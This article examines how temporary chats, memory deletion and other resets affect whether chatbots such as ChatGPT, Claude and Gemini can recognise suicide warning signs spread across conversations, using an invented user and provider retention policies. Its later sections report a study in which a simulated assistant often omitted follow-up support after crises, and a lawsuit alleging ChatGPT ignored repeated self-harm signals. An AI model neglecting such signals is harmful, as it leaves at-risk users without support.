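# Temporary chats, memory deletion and other user resets: what they do to a chatbot's view of a person at risk

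## How a chatbot comes to know, and lose, a user's history

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini produces each reply from the text its software supplies at that moment. The underlying language model keeps nothing between conversations. If ChatGPT asks a returning user how their new job is going, the software has fetched that detail from storage and added it to the text. The information an assistant carries between conversations to personalise replies is usually called memory, and it can come from saved notes or past chats.

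Users can undo much of what a chatbot has learned about them through a reset, meaning any user action that makes a later chat start without earlier context. They can open a temporary chat (Anthropic and Meta call theirs incognito), which stays out of their history and new memories. They can also delete chats or memories, log out, open a new account, or use another company's assistant.

Resets matter for safety because some signs of suicide, self-harm or violence become clear only when several conversations are read together. A reset can separate those conversations whatever the user's reason, which is usually an ordinary one.

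### Where a user's past can sit

There are five places to look, and a user who empties one of them often leaves the others full.

A chatbot's most immediate source of information about a user is the text of the current conversation. The model receives what the user has typed since the chat opened, up to a limit on how much text it can process at once. Since November 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude has worked around that limit by summarising the earlier messages of a long chat. A remark from the first hour may therefore remain only as a phrase in a summary.

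The second place a chatbot keeps a user's history is saved memory. ChatGPT saves details that the user asks it to keep or that it picks out as useful, and stores them separately from the original chats. A newer version instead keeps one broad summary, which it updates continually. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a user who wants to remove a fact completely must delete the saved memory, the chat where the fact first came up, and any file or connected app that also contains it. The "Don't mention this again" option makes the fact come up less often but does not delete it from its source. Claude keeps its notes as separate topics, which the user can open, correct or delete, and which also remain after the chat that produced them.

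Past chats are a separate store of information about the user. ChatGPT can draw on them when the setting is on. On paid plans, Claude can search them when the user asks, and it displays the search in the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. If a ChatGPT user turns memory off, keeps the old chats and later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may build new memories from those chats.

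A deleted chat disappears from the user's screen at once, but the provider keeps a copy for a period called the retention window. For ChatGPT, this is ordinarily up to a month, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and longer where security or the law requires it. During that time, neither the user nor OpenAI's support staff can restore the chat.

A court can require a company to keep chats for longer than it normally would. In 2025, during a lawsuit by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats indefinitely, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) reports that this obligation ended on 26 September 2025, though the company still held a limited set of data from April to September of that year in secure storage, for legal purposes only.

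On workplace plans, an employer's account owners can export even Claude's incognito chats. According to Google's *Temporary chats and conversation deletion control for Gemini* (2026), a workplace administrator can switch off both temporary chats and deletion in Gemini, and any retention rules in Vault, Google's archiving product, apply whatever the administrator chooses.

The last and least visible place is the separate safety records that some providers keep. One kind is a flag, a record that an automated system or a reviewer marked a conversation or account as concerning. Anthropic keeps flagged chats, and the scores its safety systems gave them, for years after an ordinary chat would have been deleted, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* Those flags concern breaches of its Usage Policy, though, and writing about feeling hopeless does not necessarily breach it. OpenAI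 has a second kind, the safety summary, which is a short, time-limited note of safety context from earlier conversations. Safety context is information about earlier risk that a provider uses to make replies safer, not to personalise them. It can remain in use when a user has turned memory off, and the memory settings that OpenAI describes include no way to read or delete it.

| Where the past sits | Who can see it | Who can delete it |
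|---|---|---|
| Text of the current conversation | The user; on many workplace plans, the employer | The user |
| Saved memory | The user, though ChatGPT's summary may omit details; on Claude workplace plans, exports also contain it | The user; on some workplace plans, a retention policy |
| Past chats | The user; on many workplace plans, the employer | The user, or an employer's retention policy |
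| Provider's stored copies | The provider, and sometimes an employer | The provider, on its own schedule, unless a law or court prevents it |
| Separate safety records | The provider | The provider |

The second row also involves parents. In ChatGPT, a parent can change some memory settings on a linked teen account, which is a minor's account connected to the parent's.

### Three weeks with one user

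Colin is invented. He is an adult with one account at one provider, and over three weeks he has four conversations that matter.

On day 2 a user asks for help with his CV and mentions that the warehouse where he worked has let him go. Late in the evening on day 9, he asks about sleep, and ends by writing that he can't see anything getting better and doesn't know why he bothers. On day 16 he asks for a few friendly lines for a card. He is giving his guitar and records to a cousin. On day 20 he opens a new chat and asks only how to put his car in his sister's name and whether he can get it done by Friday.

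Without the other three messages, the last one is a routine question about transferring a car to a relative. A good answer names the form, the fee and the waiting time. People make these transfers every day, and a reply that offered a crisis line would be baffling and faintly insulting.

Read after the other three conversations, this one shows a man who has lost his job and spoken of hopelessness giving away something valuable for the second time in a week, now with a deadline. *Warning signs of suicide*, a list from the US National Institute of Mental Health, includes both hopelessness and giving away important items. The institute urges people to get help particularly if the behaviour is new or has increased recently. That qualification matters for chatbots because recognising that a behaviour is new requires comparing conversations. Signs of this sort are longitudinal warning signs, meaning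 signs of risk that become clear only when several conversations are read together.

None of this proves that Colin is suicidal. He may be moving in with his sister because he can't pay the rent, which would explain why he has no room for the guitar and no insurance on the car. But the earlier chats do justify a different reply, one that answers the question about the car, asks how he is and offers help. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) contains the same reasoning in general terms, that a request that looks benign on its own can mean something else after earlier signs of distress. OpenAI wrote this while introducing a product, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the product.

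Even if Colin had left his settings alone, the day-20 chat would probably not have had the full story. By default, Claude remembers a user's role and professional situation but not sensitive subjects such as health, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Its memory would therefore probably have included Colin's job loss but not his remark on day 9.

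Search over past chats is unlikely to recover the missing history. ChatGPT looks for earlier context when that is likely to improve a response, and a question about car paperwork probably won't prompt it to retrieve a conversation about despair. Some of the warning signs can therefore be lost without a reset, so comparing a reset with perfect recall will overstate the harm it does.

### Ways to start afresh, and why people use them

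Resets differ in an important way that isn't clear from their product names. Some stop the current chat from drawing on the user's history, some stop future chats from drawing on the current one, and many do both.

A Claude incognito chat starts without existing memory and adds nothing to it, though the user's written preferences still apply, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT users can choose before the first message between an unpersonalised temporary chat, which ignores existing memories, and a personalised one, which may use them. Neither creates new memories. If Colin asks about the car in a personalised temporary chat, whatever saved memory holds about him is still available. If he had instead used that mode on day 9, the disclosure would never have entered memory, and the ordinary chat on day 20 would start without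 it.

A ChatGPT user can save a temporary chat, which turns it into a regular chat that may add to memory from then on, but Claude users cannot convert incognito chats. Claude also has a milder setting that turns memory off for one conversation but leaves that conversation in the history, where a later search can find it.

Users can delete history after it has been saved, but deletion may not remove all of it. If Colin deletes either the day-9 chat or a memory drawn from it, the other may remain. Claude users can also pause memory, which keeps the existing entries, or reset it, which permanently deletes them all.

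When a user logs out or opens a new account, the old record may be intact, but the new chat has no connection to it. When a user changes provider, the new company has never had the record, though some history can be carried over. Anthropic, for example, has an experimental feature for importing memories from other assistants and exporting Claude's own.

The companies that offer private chats suggest mundane reasons for using them. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* recommends incognito chats for sensitive brainstorming, confidential strategy, or a conversation without old context. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* mentions private questions and ideas outside a person's usual style. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) gives health, loans and career advice as examples. These announcements promote a feature and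 give no usage figures, so they can't establish how often people in distress use it. People may also have other ordinary reasons, such as sharing a tablet with a spouse, planning a surprise party, or wanting an assistant to stop bringing up a diet they've abandoned.

A reset is therefore weak evidence of anything. Colin might open his day-20 chat in temporary mode to hide what he is planning or to keep vehicle paperwork out of his history, and the act would look the same either way.

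### How memory and its off switches arrived

The first of these controls was a toggle that let ChatGPT users turn off their chat history. OpenAI introduced it on 25 April 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Will Let Users Decide Whether AI Will Train on Their Data* (2023). According to OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT*, conversations started with history off did not appear in the sidebar and were not used to train models, but OpenAI still kept them for a limited time to check for abuse. Even with this first control, then, OpenAI could still hold conversations that the user could no longer see.

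The toggle controlled both chat history and training, though people wanted to set them separately. Anyone who refused to have their chats used for training also lost their history, a design that BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade* called "pretty terrible". In late April 2024, OpenAI added a setting that let users keep their history while opting out of training.

Before ChatGPT had memory, each new conversation started without the earlier ones, so hiding a chat did not change what information ChatGPT had in the next one. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced on 13 February that the company was starting to test memory with a small portion of free and paying users. It also introduced temporary chat. OpenAI released memory more widely on 5 September 2024.

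On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as the saved notes. Paying subscribers got this first, and free users got a lighter version on 3 June. For someone like Colin, this was the important change, because previously only what was saved in a note carried over from one chat to the next. Now any past conversation might shape the next one, so a reset could remove far more.

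Competitors followed within months. Claude became able to search past chats on 11 August 2025. Google announced on 13 August (the date given in PPC Land's *Gemini introduces temporary chats and personalization features*) that Gemini would learn from past chats by default, and it launched Temporary Chats alongside. On 11 September Anthropic released memory for Team plans, along with incognito chats, which free users also received. Free users did not get memory until 2 March 2026, nearly six months later.

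In 2024, ChatGPT's temporary chats did not use memory, but now they can. The label has not changed, so anyone judging a control should check what it currently does.

Chatbot memory has become more capable. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports OpenAI's own figures for factual recall, which rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. Anthropic replaced Claude's daily memory summary with individual entries on 10 July 2026, and on 25 August it added the setting that lets users include sensitive topics.

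In May 2026, Meta and OpenAI announced different approaches to retaining information from users' chats. Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026) gives 13 May as the date Meta introduced a mode for its assistant that runs in an environment Meta says it cannot see into. The mode does not save conversations, and messages disappear by default. On 14 May, OpenAI published its account of safety summaries, which carry a warning from one chat to another even when the user has turned personalisation off. If Meta's description is right, it has no transcript from which to write such a summary afterwards.

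Anyone who designs or judges a reset must determine whether it erases the warning and whether the provider may keep what the user asked it to delete. The first question depends on which of the five places held Colin's earlier messages, which of those places his reset reached, and whether anything would have connected the messages to a question about a car. The second arises if Colin deletes the conversation from day 9, because he is then asking the company to delete the information most likely to make its assistant careful with him on day 20.

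## Finding out what each control erases

Colin could have written his day-9 message in a temporary chat, or deleted it the next morning. Whether any of it remains on day 20 depends on the product, the type of account and, in one case, whether his phone locked during the chat. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all have something called a temporary chat, but they differ in how long a copy exists and who can read it.

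### Tracing one sentence

The easiest way to find out what a control erases is to pick one sentence, such as Colin's remark that he can't see anything getting better, apply the control, and ask four questions.

1. Can the sentence still reach the model in a later chat? Saved memory, past chats and the user's standing instructions are separate routes, and each needs its own answer. For a temporary mode, ask also which earlier material can enter the private chat itself.
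2. Can the user still find it? The places to look are the chat history, the list of memories, saved files and connected apps.
3. Does the provider still hold a copy, and for how long? The headline figure usually has exceptions for legal duties, security, human review or feedback.
4. Can a safety system still use it? A company may store a chat "for safety" without any of it affecting a later reply.

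Anyone can check the first answer with a harmless test. A tester tells the assistant in an ordinary chat that her tortoise is called Gerald, applies the control, then opens a new chat and asks for the tortoise's name. She should ask directly, because ChatGPT looks up earlier context only when it is likely to improve a response, so a reply that doesn't mention Gerald would otherwise prove little. The second answer takes a few minutes of looking through menus.

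Outsiders mostly have to take the company's word on the third question. The fourth is the hardest to answer from public documents. Providers often reserve the right to use chats to protect people, which could mean searching for abuse of the service or answering a distressed user more carefully.

Each answer also needs a date and an account type. Microsoft's *Privacy controls*, for example, covers only personal accounts on a version of the Copilot app that came out on 18 August 2026. Separate articles cover older versions of the app and work accounts.

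### What the temporary modes leave behind

ChatGPT has two kinds of temporary chat, and a user cannot switch between them once the conversation has started. According to OpenAI, the personalised kind can use memories, custom instructions and plugins, while the unpersonalised kind uses none of them. OpenAI may keep a copy of either kind for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and it does not train its models on the chat unless the user later saves it. Choosing either kind does not turn off OpenAI's separate use of safety context in rare, high-risk situations.

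The 30 days apply to OpenAI's own copy. A user can open a temporary chat with a GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT), and some GPTs send data to outside services. Those services may keep the data for longer and use it for other purposes.

Anthropic keeps Claude's incognito chats for 30 days by default, or longer if they are flagged or an organisation on its Enterprise plan has set a longer period. They don't appear in later searches of past chats. The user's preferences still apply, however. If Colin had written in his preferences that he had just lost his job and wanted gentle answers, Claude would have that information even in an incognito chat he opened to get away from his history.

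Gemini's window is far shorter. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that Google stores temporary chats with the user's account for 72 hours. Gemini uses the last 24 hours of the chat as context for replies. A remark from Monday morning should therefore be out of that context by Tuesday afternoon, even if the user has kept the same chat open.

The University of Michigan's *Delete and start temporary chats in Google Gemini* warns staff and students that they lose access to a temporary chat as soon as they leave it. Google still keeps the conversation for the rest of the 72 hours.

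Google does not train its models on temporary chats, but it does use them, with help from human reviewers, to protect its users and the public. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, and as the notice is worded, this could include a temporary chat reviewed for safety. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. A copy of Colin's message might therefore remain for years after the 72 hours but be useless as a warning about him, because nothing would link it to him.

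Copilot's controls depend on who provides the account. Microsoft does not list a temporary chat among the privacy controls for personal accounts, but work and school accounts have one. Microsoft says in guidance dated February 2026 that a temporary chat neither uses nor stores personalised information, and that neither the user nor Copilot can return to it. However, the employer may keep the conversation under its own retention policy, and an IT administrator may be able to read it during that time. An employee who writes about despair in a temporary chat may therefore not have hidden it from his workplace.

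Grok, xAI's chatbot, has a mode called Private Chat. In a consumer FAQ dated 12 May, xAI (2025) promises to delete these conversations within 30 days, unless it has already detached them from the account or must keep them for safety, security or legal reasons. The user cannot see them afterwards.

Those answers do not mention Grok's memory, which was then a few weeks old, but they describe a setting that lets Grok personalise replies using the user's activity on the social network X. Someone tracing Private Chat should test both memory and X activity, and treat terms from May 2025 only as a starting point.

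The table describes each temporary mode, including Meta's, which works differently from the rest. "Autumn 2026" means the company's help pages as they stood then.

| Mode and date | What can still reach the model in the chat | What the user can see afterwards | What the provider stores | What safety systems may use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personalised temporary chat (autumn 2026) | Memories, custom instructions, plugins | Nothing, unless the user saves the chat | A copy for up to 30 days | The copy; safety context from earlier chats in rare cases |
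| ChatGPT, unpersonalised temporary chat (autumn 2026) | None of those three | Nothing, unless the user saves the chat | A copy for up to 30 days | The copy; safety context from earlier chats in rare cases |
| Claude, incognito chat (autumn 2026) | Preferences and styles, but no memory | Nothing | A copy for 30 days by default | The copy; flagged chats for longer |
| Gemini, temporary chat (August 2026) | The last 24 hours of the same chat; test for saved instructions and memory | Nothing | A copy for 72 hours; reviewed chats for up to three years | The copy, with human review |
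| Copilot, temporary chat on work and school accounts (February 2026) | No memory | Nothing | Depends on the organisation's policy | Microsoft does not specify |
| Grok, Private Chat (May 2025) | xAI does not specify | Nothing | A copy for up to 30 days, with exceptions | Copies that xAI keeps for safety reasons |
| Meta AI, Incognito Chat (May 2026) | The current session, which the phone supplies | Nothing by default | Nothing, according to Meta | Guardrails inside the chat |

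### Deleting a chat, deleting a memory and turning memory off

Colin might reasonably expect any one of these acts to accomplish the other two. In most products it doesn't.

ChatGPT has the most combinations of controls. A saved memory and the chat it came from must be deleted separately, so if a user deletes only the memory, ChatGPT may pick up the fact again from the old chat. OpenAI may also keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

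The effect of turning memory off in ChatGPT depends on which switch the user chooses, and the switches vary by account. When a user turns off "Reference chat history", ChatGPT deletes within 30 days what it has derived from past chats, but keeps the chats and the saved memories. Turning off "Reference saved memories" also turns off the use of chat history. In the newer version, "Delete and turn off memory" clears the remembered information shown in the summary but leaves every chat in place.

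If Colin had uploaded a list of his debts on day 9 and ChatGPT had saved it to his Library, the product's file store, deleting the conversation would not delete the list. The usual 30-day limit for deleted conversations also does not apply to chats that OpenAI had already detached from the account. Archiving a chat hides it but does not change how long OpenAI keeps it.

ChatGPT also has two features that separate conversations without deleting anything. Messages in a locked chat do not personalise regular chats, but the locked chat can still draw on regular memory. If the user later unlocks it permanently, the whole conversation may feed into memory. With project-only memory, chats in a project can refer to each other but not to anything outside it. A user who talks about difficult nights in such a project and does paperwork in other chats therefore creates much the same gap in the chatbot's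 view as a reset would, perhaps without thinking of it as a privacy measure.

A deleted Claude chat disappears from the history immediately and from Anthropic's back-end storage within 30 days. Anthropic's storage policy does not cover what happens to a memory entry when the user deletes the chat it came from, so a designer should assume the entry stays until a test shows otherwise.

If a user has allowed training on their chats, Anthropic may also keep a de-identified copy in its training systems for up to five years. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but cannot remove it from a model that Anthropic has already trained. Claude cannot look up Colin's history in either the de-identified copy or the trained model.

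Gemini ties deleting a chat to deleting the memory of it. Its memory feature refers to the user's saved chats and generates insights from them, and Google tells users who want to stop Gemini personalising from a particular chat to delete that chat. For someone who wants to be forgotten, this is by far the simplest of the five arrangements. It also leaves the assistant with less information about them afterwards, because no separate note survives the deletion.

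Another reason the loss could be larger in Gemini is that, with memory on, it may use sensitive information from chats to personalise replies, as Google warns. Claude leaves sensitive subjects out of memory by default. If Colin had kept the chat, Gemini could have used his day 9 remark on day 20.

Turning off Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting affects only future chats, which Google then keeps for 72 hours, the same as temporary chats. Older chats stay until the user deletes them or Google deletes them automatically, by default after 18 months. The user can change this to 3 or 36 months, or turn automatic deletion off. Instructions the user has saved for Gemini stay until the user deletes them separately.

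Copilot keeps a user's saved memories after the user switches them off, and Microsoft deletes them only if the user also asks for that. When a user switches off chat history, Copilot waits 30 days and then deletes the inferences it has made from earlier conversations, but it restores them if the user switches chat history back on within 30 days of the deletion.

Microsoft says that when someone with a work account deletes every chat in which a fact appeared, Copilot also removes that fact within seven days from the details it derived from chat history. A saved memory of the same fact has to be deleted separately. Employers can't use their usual retention tools to clear these memories, so a company policy that deletes staff's Copilot chats after three months doesn't delete the memories on the same schedule.

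Grok users can delete one conversation or all of them, and xAI may take up to 30 days to erase them. Users can also remove individual memories or turn memory off, as Dataconomy's *Elon Musk Grok now remembers what you said* (2025) reported when the feature was in beta. xAI does not explain in its answers for consumers whether deleting a chat also removes a memory drawn from it.

Deleting only part of a person's history can mislead a chatbot more than deleting all of it. Suppose ChatGPT saved a memory on day 2 that Colin was looking for warehouse work, and on day 10 he deleted only the late-night conversation. The day-20 chat could then start with an accurate but incomplete picture of a man busy applying for jobs, which would make the car question look even more routine than it would with no history.

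### How Meta's Incognito Chat keeps Meta out

Every temporary mode described so far leaves someone with a readable copy of the chat for a while. Meta based its advertising for Incognito Chat on this point, arguing that other companies can still see the questions and answers in their incognito modes. Incognito Chat is available through WhatsApp and the Meta AI app and runs on a system called Private Processing.

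The central component is a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a processor. Outsiders cannot view or alter the data inside it while the processor is working, or change the code that is running. The company that runs a server normally controls the software that manages its virtual machines, and could use that software to look inside them. PPC Land's *Meta’s WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* explains that Meta uses a feature of AMD's processors that encrypts a virtual machine's memory, so the managing software no longer has to be trusted.

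When a user sends a message, the sealed environment first gives the phone measurements of the code it is running. The phone connects only if these match a ledger held by a third party. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the phone then encrypts the message with a temporary key that neither Meta nor WhatsApp can access, and the AI model processes it inside the sealed environment. A third party relays the traffic, which helps to hide the user's internet address.

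The sealed machine does not store the conversation between messages. The phone sends the context again with each new request, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp launches Incognito Chat for private AI conversations*. If Colin's fifth message refers to his first, the model can follow the reference only because his phone has just sent both.

Meta AI's incognito chat loses its context when the session ends, and closing the app or locking the phone ends the session, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* and Quartz (2026). People can also lose a Claude incognito chat or a Gemini temporary chat by closing or leaving it by mistake, but in Meta's mode the phone only has to lock. Someone who writes that things are not getting better, puts the phone down for ten minutes and comes back to a locked screen may find that the assistant no longer has the remark.

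On 19 August, three months after the launch, Meta's announcement still described a rollout over the coming months, so many users may not have the feature yet. The claim that nobody can read the chats comes from Meta, but it is better supported than an ordinary retention promise because the phone checks the code before sending anything. The check can confirm that the approved code is running, but it cannot rule out a flaw in that code or in the hardware.

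Alan Woodward, a British cybersecurity academic, told the BBC that he thinks people's questions to an AI should stay private because some are very personal, but he worried about accountability for the answers. Adom Online's *WhatsApp launches totally private ‘incognito’ conversations with its AI chatbot* reports that neither the user nor Meta can retrieve the messages once they disappear, so it could be impossible to establish whether a chat had contributed to harm or to a suicide. Families have brought wrongful death lawsuits against several AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, and such allegations are hard to prove or rebut without a transcript. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the wider problem of who can scrutinise an AI system when its maker cannot see what users asked.

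Will Cathcart, Meta's head of WhatsApp, replied that the guardrails still work. He said the mode would handle only text at first, and the assistant would err on the side of caution and refuse requests that could be harmful or illegal. In defense of the mode, he told reporters that people now bring important personal matters to AI systems, and that they shouldn't always have to reveal such details to the firms that run them, Good Morning America reported.

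Cathcart's reply deals with part of the problem. A filter inside the sealed machine can refuse an openly dangerous request without anyone at Meta reading it, so a chat can be private from the company and still have safeguards. But Woodward was concerned with what investigators could learn afterwards, and the filter leaves them no record. It also would not help Colin on day 20. Asking how to transfer a car is neither harmful nor illegal, so nothing would trigger a filter that can check only the current session.

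### When a court suspended OpenAI's deletions

A retention window is how long a company plans to keep chats, but a court can order it to keep them longer. In 2025, the court in The New York Times's lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats. The order was already in force when OpenAI appeared before the magistrate judge on 27 May.

The order covered people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and most businesses that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. OpenAI, a party to the case, says it kept chats that it would normally have removed within 30 days, including those that users had deleted. The company objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments, asked the magistrate judge to reconsider and appealed to the district judge.

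The order did not affect two groups of customers. The first was customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, which the court excluded, and on the education plan, which OpenAI also lists as unaffected. The second was businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores the text of requests or replies and so had nothing to preserve. If Meta's description of Incognito Chat is right, Meta would have nothing to preserve from those chats under a similar order either.

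OpenAI resumed its usual deletions when its obligation to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. It still held some older data because the plaintiffs continued to demand it, but it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

The order would have reduced privacy for a user like Colin without making him safer. If he had deleted his day-9 chat in June 2025, OpenAI would have moved the text to a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations. ChatGPT could not have used it to answer him on day 20, and OpenAI would not have been permitted to act on the warning it contained.

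### Which controls shut out the provider as well as the model

Turning memory off limits only the information available to the model. The user and the company still have the chats, and with ChatGPT a limited amount of safety context may still reach the model. ChatGPT's personalised temporary chat hides even less of the past, since the model can still use existing memories. It only keeps the new conversation from influencing later ones.

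Most of the other controls work in two stages. When a user leaves a temporary chat in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the chatbot can no longer use the conversation to personalise later replies, but the company keeps it until the retention window closes. Deleting an ordinary chat works the same way if no saved memory or file is left over. Grok's private mode probably does too, though the question about its memory remains open. Copilot's also works this way, but an employer may keep its own copy on its own schedule.

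The length of the second stage affects whether a company still has Colin's message when he asks about the car on day 20. He wrote the message late on day 9. If he wrote it in a temporary chat with Gemini, Google's ordinary copy would be gone by late on day 12. If he used ChatGPT or Claude, the copy could last until day 39. OpenAI or Anthropic might therefore still have the message that would change the meaning of his question, but Google would not, unless a reviewer had happened to read it. The 30-day window does not establish whether a company may use such a copy to change a reply.

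Only Meta's Incognito Chat is designed to keep the provider from seeing any of the conversation, so Meta could not later notice a pattern, produce the chat for a court or write a safety summary. For a warning to pass from one incognito chat to the next, the user's phone would have to carry it, because the model gets its context from the phone.

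## Estimating how much warning a reset removes

If the assistant can't see Colin's day-9 message on day 20, it has lost one conversation out of four. How much warning it has lost depends on how many conversations it needs to recognise a pattern and on which ones he hid. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the size of the loss.

Suppose that each of the four conversations contains one sign, and that a safety system recognises the pattern whenever it can read at least three of them. If Colin hides nothing, the system always recognises the pattern. Now suppose that he hides each conversation with a probability of one quarter, independently of the others. The system still succeeds if he hides none of the four, which has a probability of 0.75⁴, or about 32%. It also succeeds if he hides exactly one, which has a probability of 4 × 0.25 × 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance that the system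 recognises the pattern therefore falls from 100% to about 74%.

If he hides each conversation with probability one half, the same calculation gives 5/16, or about 31%. Doubling the probability of hiding removes well over twice as much warning, because the rule still works when one conversation is missing but not when two are.

This version suits a system that looks back over a whole account. The assistant that answers Colin on day 20 needs only two of the three earlier chats, because it always has the current one.

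| Chance that Colin hides each conversation | Recognition if he can hide any of the four | Recognition if the day-20 chat is always visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| One quarter | 74% | 84% |
| One half | 31% | 50% |
| Three quarters | 5% | 16% |

Resets also reduce false alarms. If Colin is only moving in with his sister, a system with less of his history is less likely to wrongly flag him as at risk.

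The amount of warning lost also depends on the kind of reset. If Colin opened an unpersonalised temporary chat on day 20, he would hide all three earlier conversations, and the assistant could recognise nothing unless the provider supplied separate safety context. If he instead used a temporary chat only on day 9, the other three conversations would remain, but they reveal very little without the day-9 conversation. The rule of three must therefore be wrong to imply that the system would lose nothing.

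### When people hide their worst conversations

The calculation is wrong there because it assumes every conversation is equally informative and equally likely to disappear. People have the most reason to hide the conversations that reveal the most, and companies promote their private modes for sensitive subjects like these.

A stricter rule, closer to Colin's case, requires the day-9 conversation and at least two of the other three. If he hides each of the four with a probability of 25%, the chance of recognition is about 63%. If he instead hides the day-9 conversation with a probability of 70% and each of the others with a probability of 10%, he still hides one conversation in four on average, but the chance of recognition drops to about 29%.

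An analyst who kept counting all conversations equally would miss this. With the same lopsided hiding, the original any-three rule gives 80%, which looks better than 74%. An average hiding rate is therefore a poor guide to the loss, and the analyst needs the rate for the conversations that matter most.

Differences between people can mislead in the same way. If half of all users hide nothing and the other half hide each conversation with a probability of one half, the average is again one quarter. The original rule then recognises about 66% of patterns overall, but this combines 100% in the first group with only 31% in the second. If most of the people in danger are in the second group, the overall figure greatly overstates how well the system works for them.

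Warning signs may also cluster, so hiding one chat could remove several of them. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, found a related kind of clustering when they looked for eight risky behaviours in chatbots' replies, such as claiming emotions or asking a user to stay because the chatbot would miss them. Their data included 6,237 replies in 705 conversations from a study of chats linked to delusions.

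When a reply contained one of these behaviours, the next reply was about 3.6 times (for claims of emotion) to 7.3 times (for encouraging attachment) more likely than usual to contain it too. Different behaviours also appeared in the same reply between 3.6 and 15.3 times as often as they would by chance. The team left out one behaviour, encouraging privacy violations, because it had too few examples.

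These figures describe what chatbots wrote within single conversations, so they can't show how a user's warning signs are spread over several weeks. But they are a reason to distrust any estimate that treats warning signs as independent. If users' signs cluster in a similar way, someone could delete ten ordinary chats without removing any evidence, then remove most of it by deleting the chats from one bad night.

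### What an assistant does with the history it has

The calculation so far assumes that an assistant always recognizes risk once it can see enough conversations, but real assistants are less reliable. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) studied how an assistant with memory treats someone after a crisis, using simulations to avoid putting anyone at risk.

They built simulated users from chat histories donated by 22 people, each covering at least six months of conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They varied the users' tone and knowledge of health to produce 1,584 versions. One language model played the user and another, Google's open model Gemma 4-31B, played the assistant, over 60 sessions. The assistant could save dated facts about the user, and its software supplied those facts and summaries of recent sessions before each reply.

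At the halfway point, the researchers inserted a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. In some runs the user never mentioned it again, and in others returned to it one to three times. A control set had no crisis. With three kinds of crisis and three versions of each, this came to 14,256 simulations.

The team then judged the assistant's advice with CARE, a framework they had developed with three mental health professionals. It covers whether advice is well timed and whether anything is missing. Advice is premature if it pushes someone towards longer-term steps before they are ready, and it lags if it keeps offering immediate coping techniques after they are ready to move on.

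About 21% of the assistant's advice was premature when the user never returned to the crisis, compared with about 15% when the user did. In chats about a crisis, 7.4% of its advice was premature, compared with 2.3% in matched calm stretches of the same simulated history, so a general tendency to rush doesn't fully explain the problem. The assistant did worst with users who became upset and then disengaged.

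The assistant was openly unhelpful in fewer than 2% of sessions, so it would have scored well on a test that counted only harmful replies. It was far more likely to leave out support that the clinicians expected, most often by failing to follow up or to help plan what to do next. After a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, it left out expected support in 59% of the scored sessions if the user never raised the crisis again, and in 31% if the user did. For anxiety, the figures were 83% and 67%.

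On day 20, Colin needs the assistant to follow up on his day-9 remark. An assistant could have that remark in memory and still answer only the question about the car.

The simulations cannot show how much a history helps, because the assistant had memory in all three versions. The omission rate was lower when users returned to the crisis, which might mean that a reminder from the user does more than a stored record, or only that a session about a crisis offers more openings for support. OpenAI's tests of its own safety summaries come closer to measuring what earlier conversations add.

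Min and colleagues also included users who claimed to be fine while showing signs of distress, and about 89% of the assistant's advice to them was well timed. This result may not apply to Colin, who mentions only a car, because each of those users began by mentioning the earlier crisis. The study also relied on language models to judge most of the replies, and it did not measure whether anyone would have been safer.

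### Two lawsuits over histories that survived

Two families have sued OpenAI over deaths in which, by their account, the warning signs remained in ordinary chats. Their claims are allegations.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork, and died by suicide in April 2025. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by his parents' lawyers at Edelson PC, he left ChatGPT's memory on, the default setting. The lawyers allege that he mentioned suicide 213 times and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

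Fortune (2025) reported the same totals and added that ChatGPT allegedly gave him crisis resources sometimes but often did not. If the figures are right, a simple weekly count would have shown the change without anyone having to interpret subtle hints across conversations.

Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to ignore this evidence and assume innocent intent in each new interaction. The firm also claims that OpenAI's moderation system scored the last image he uploaded at 0% for self-harm risk, despite months of relevant conversation before it. A system that scores one item at a time can also miss the risk in Colin's question about the car, even when his whole history is stored.

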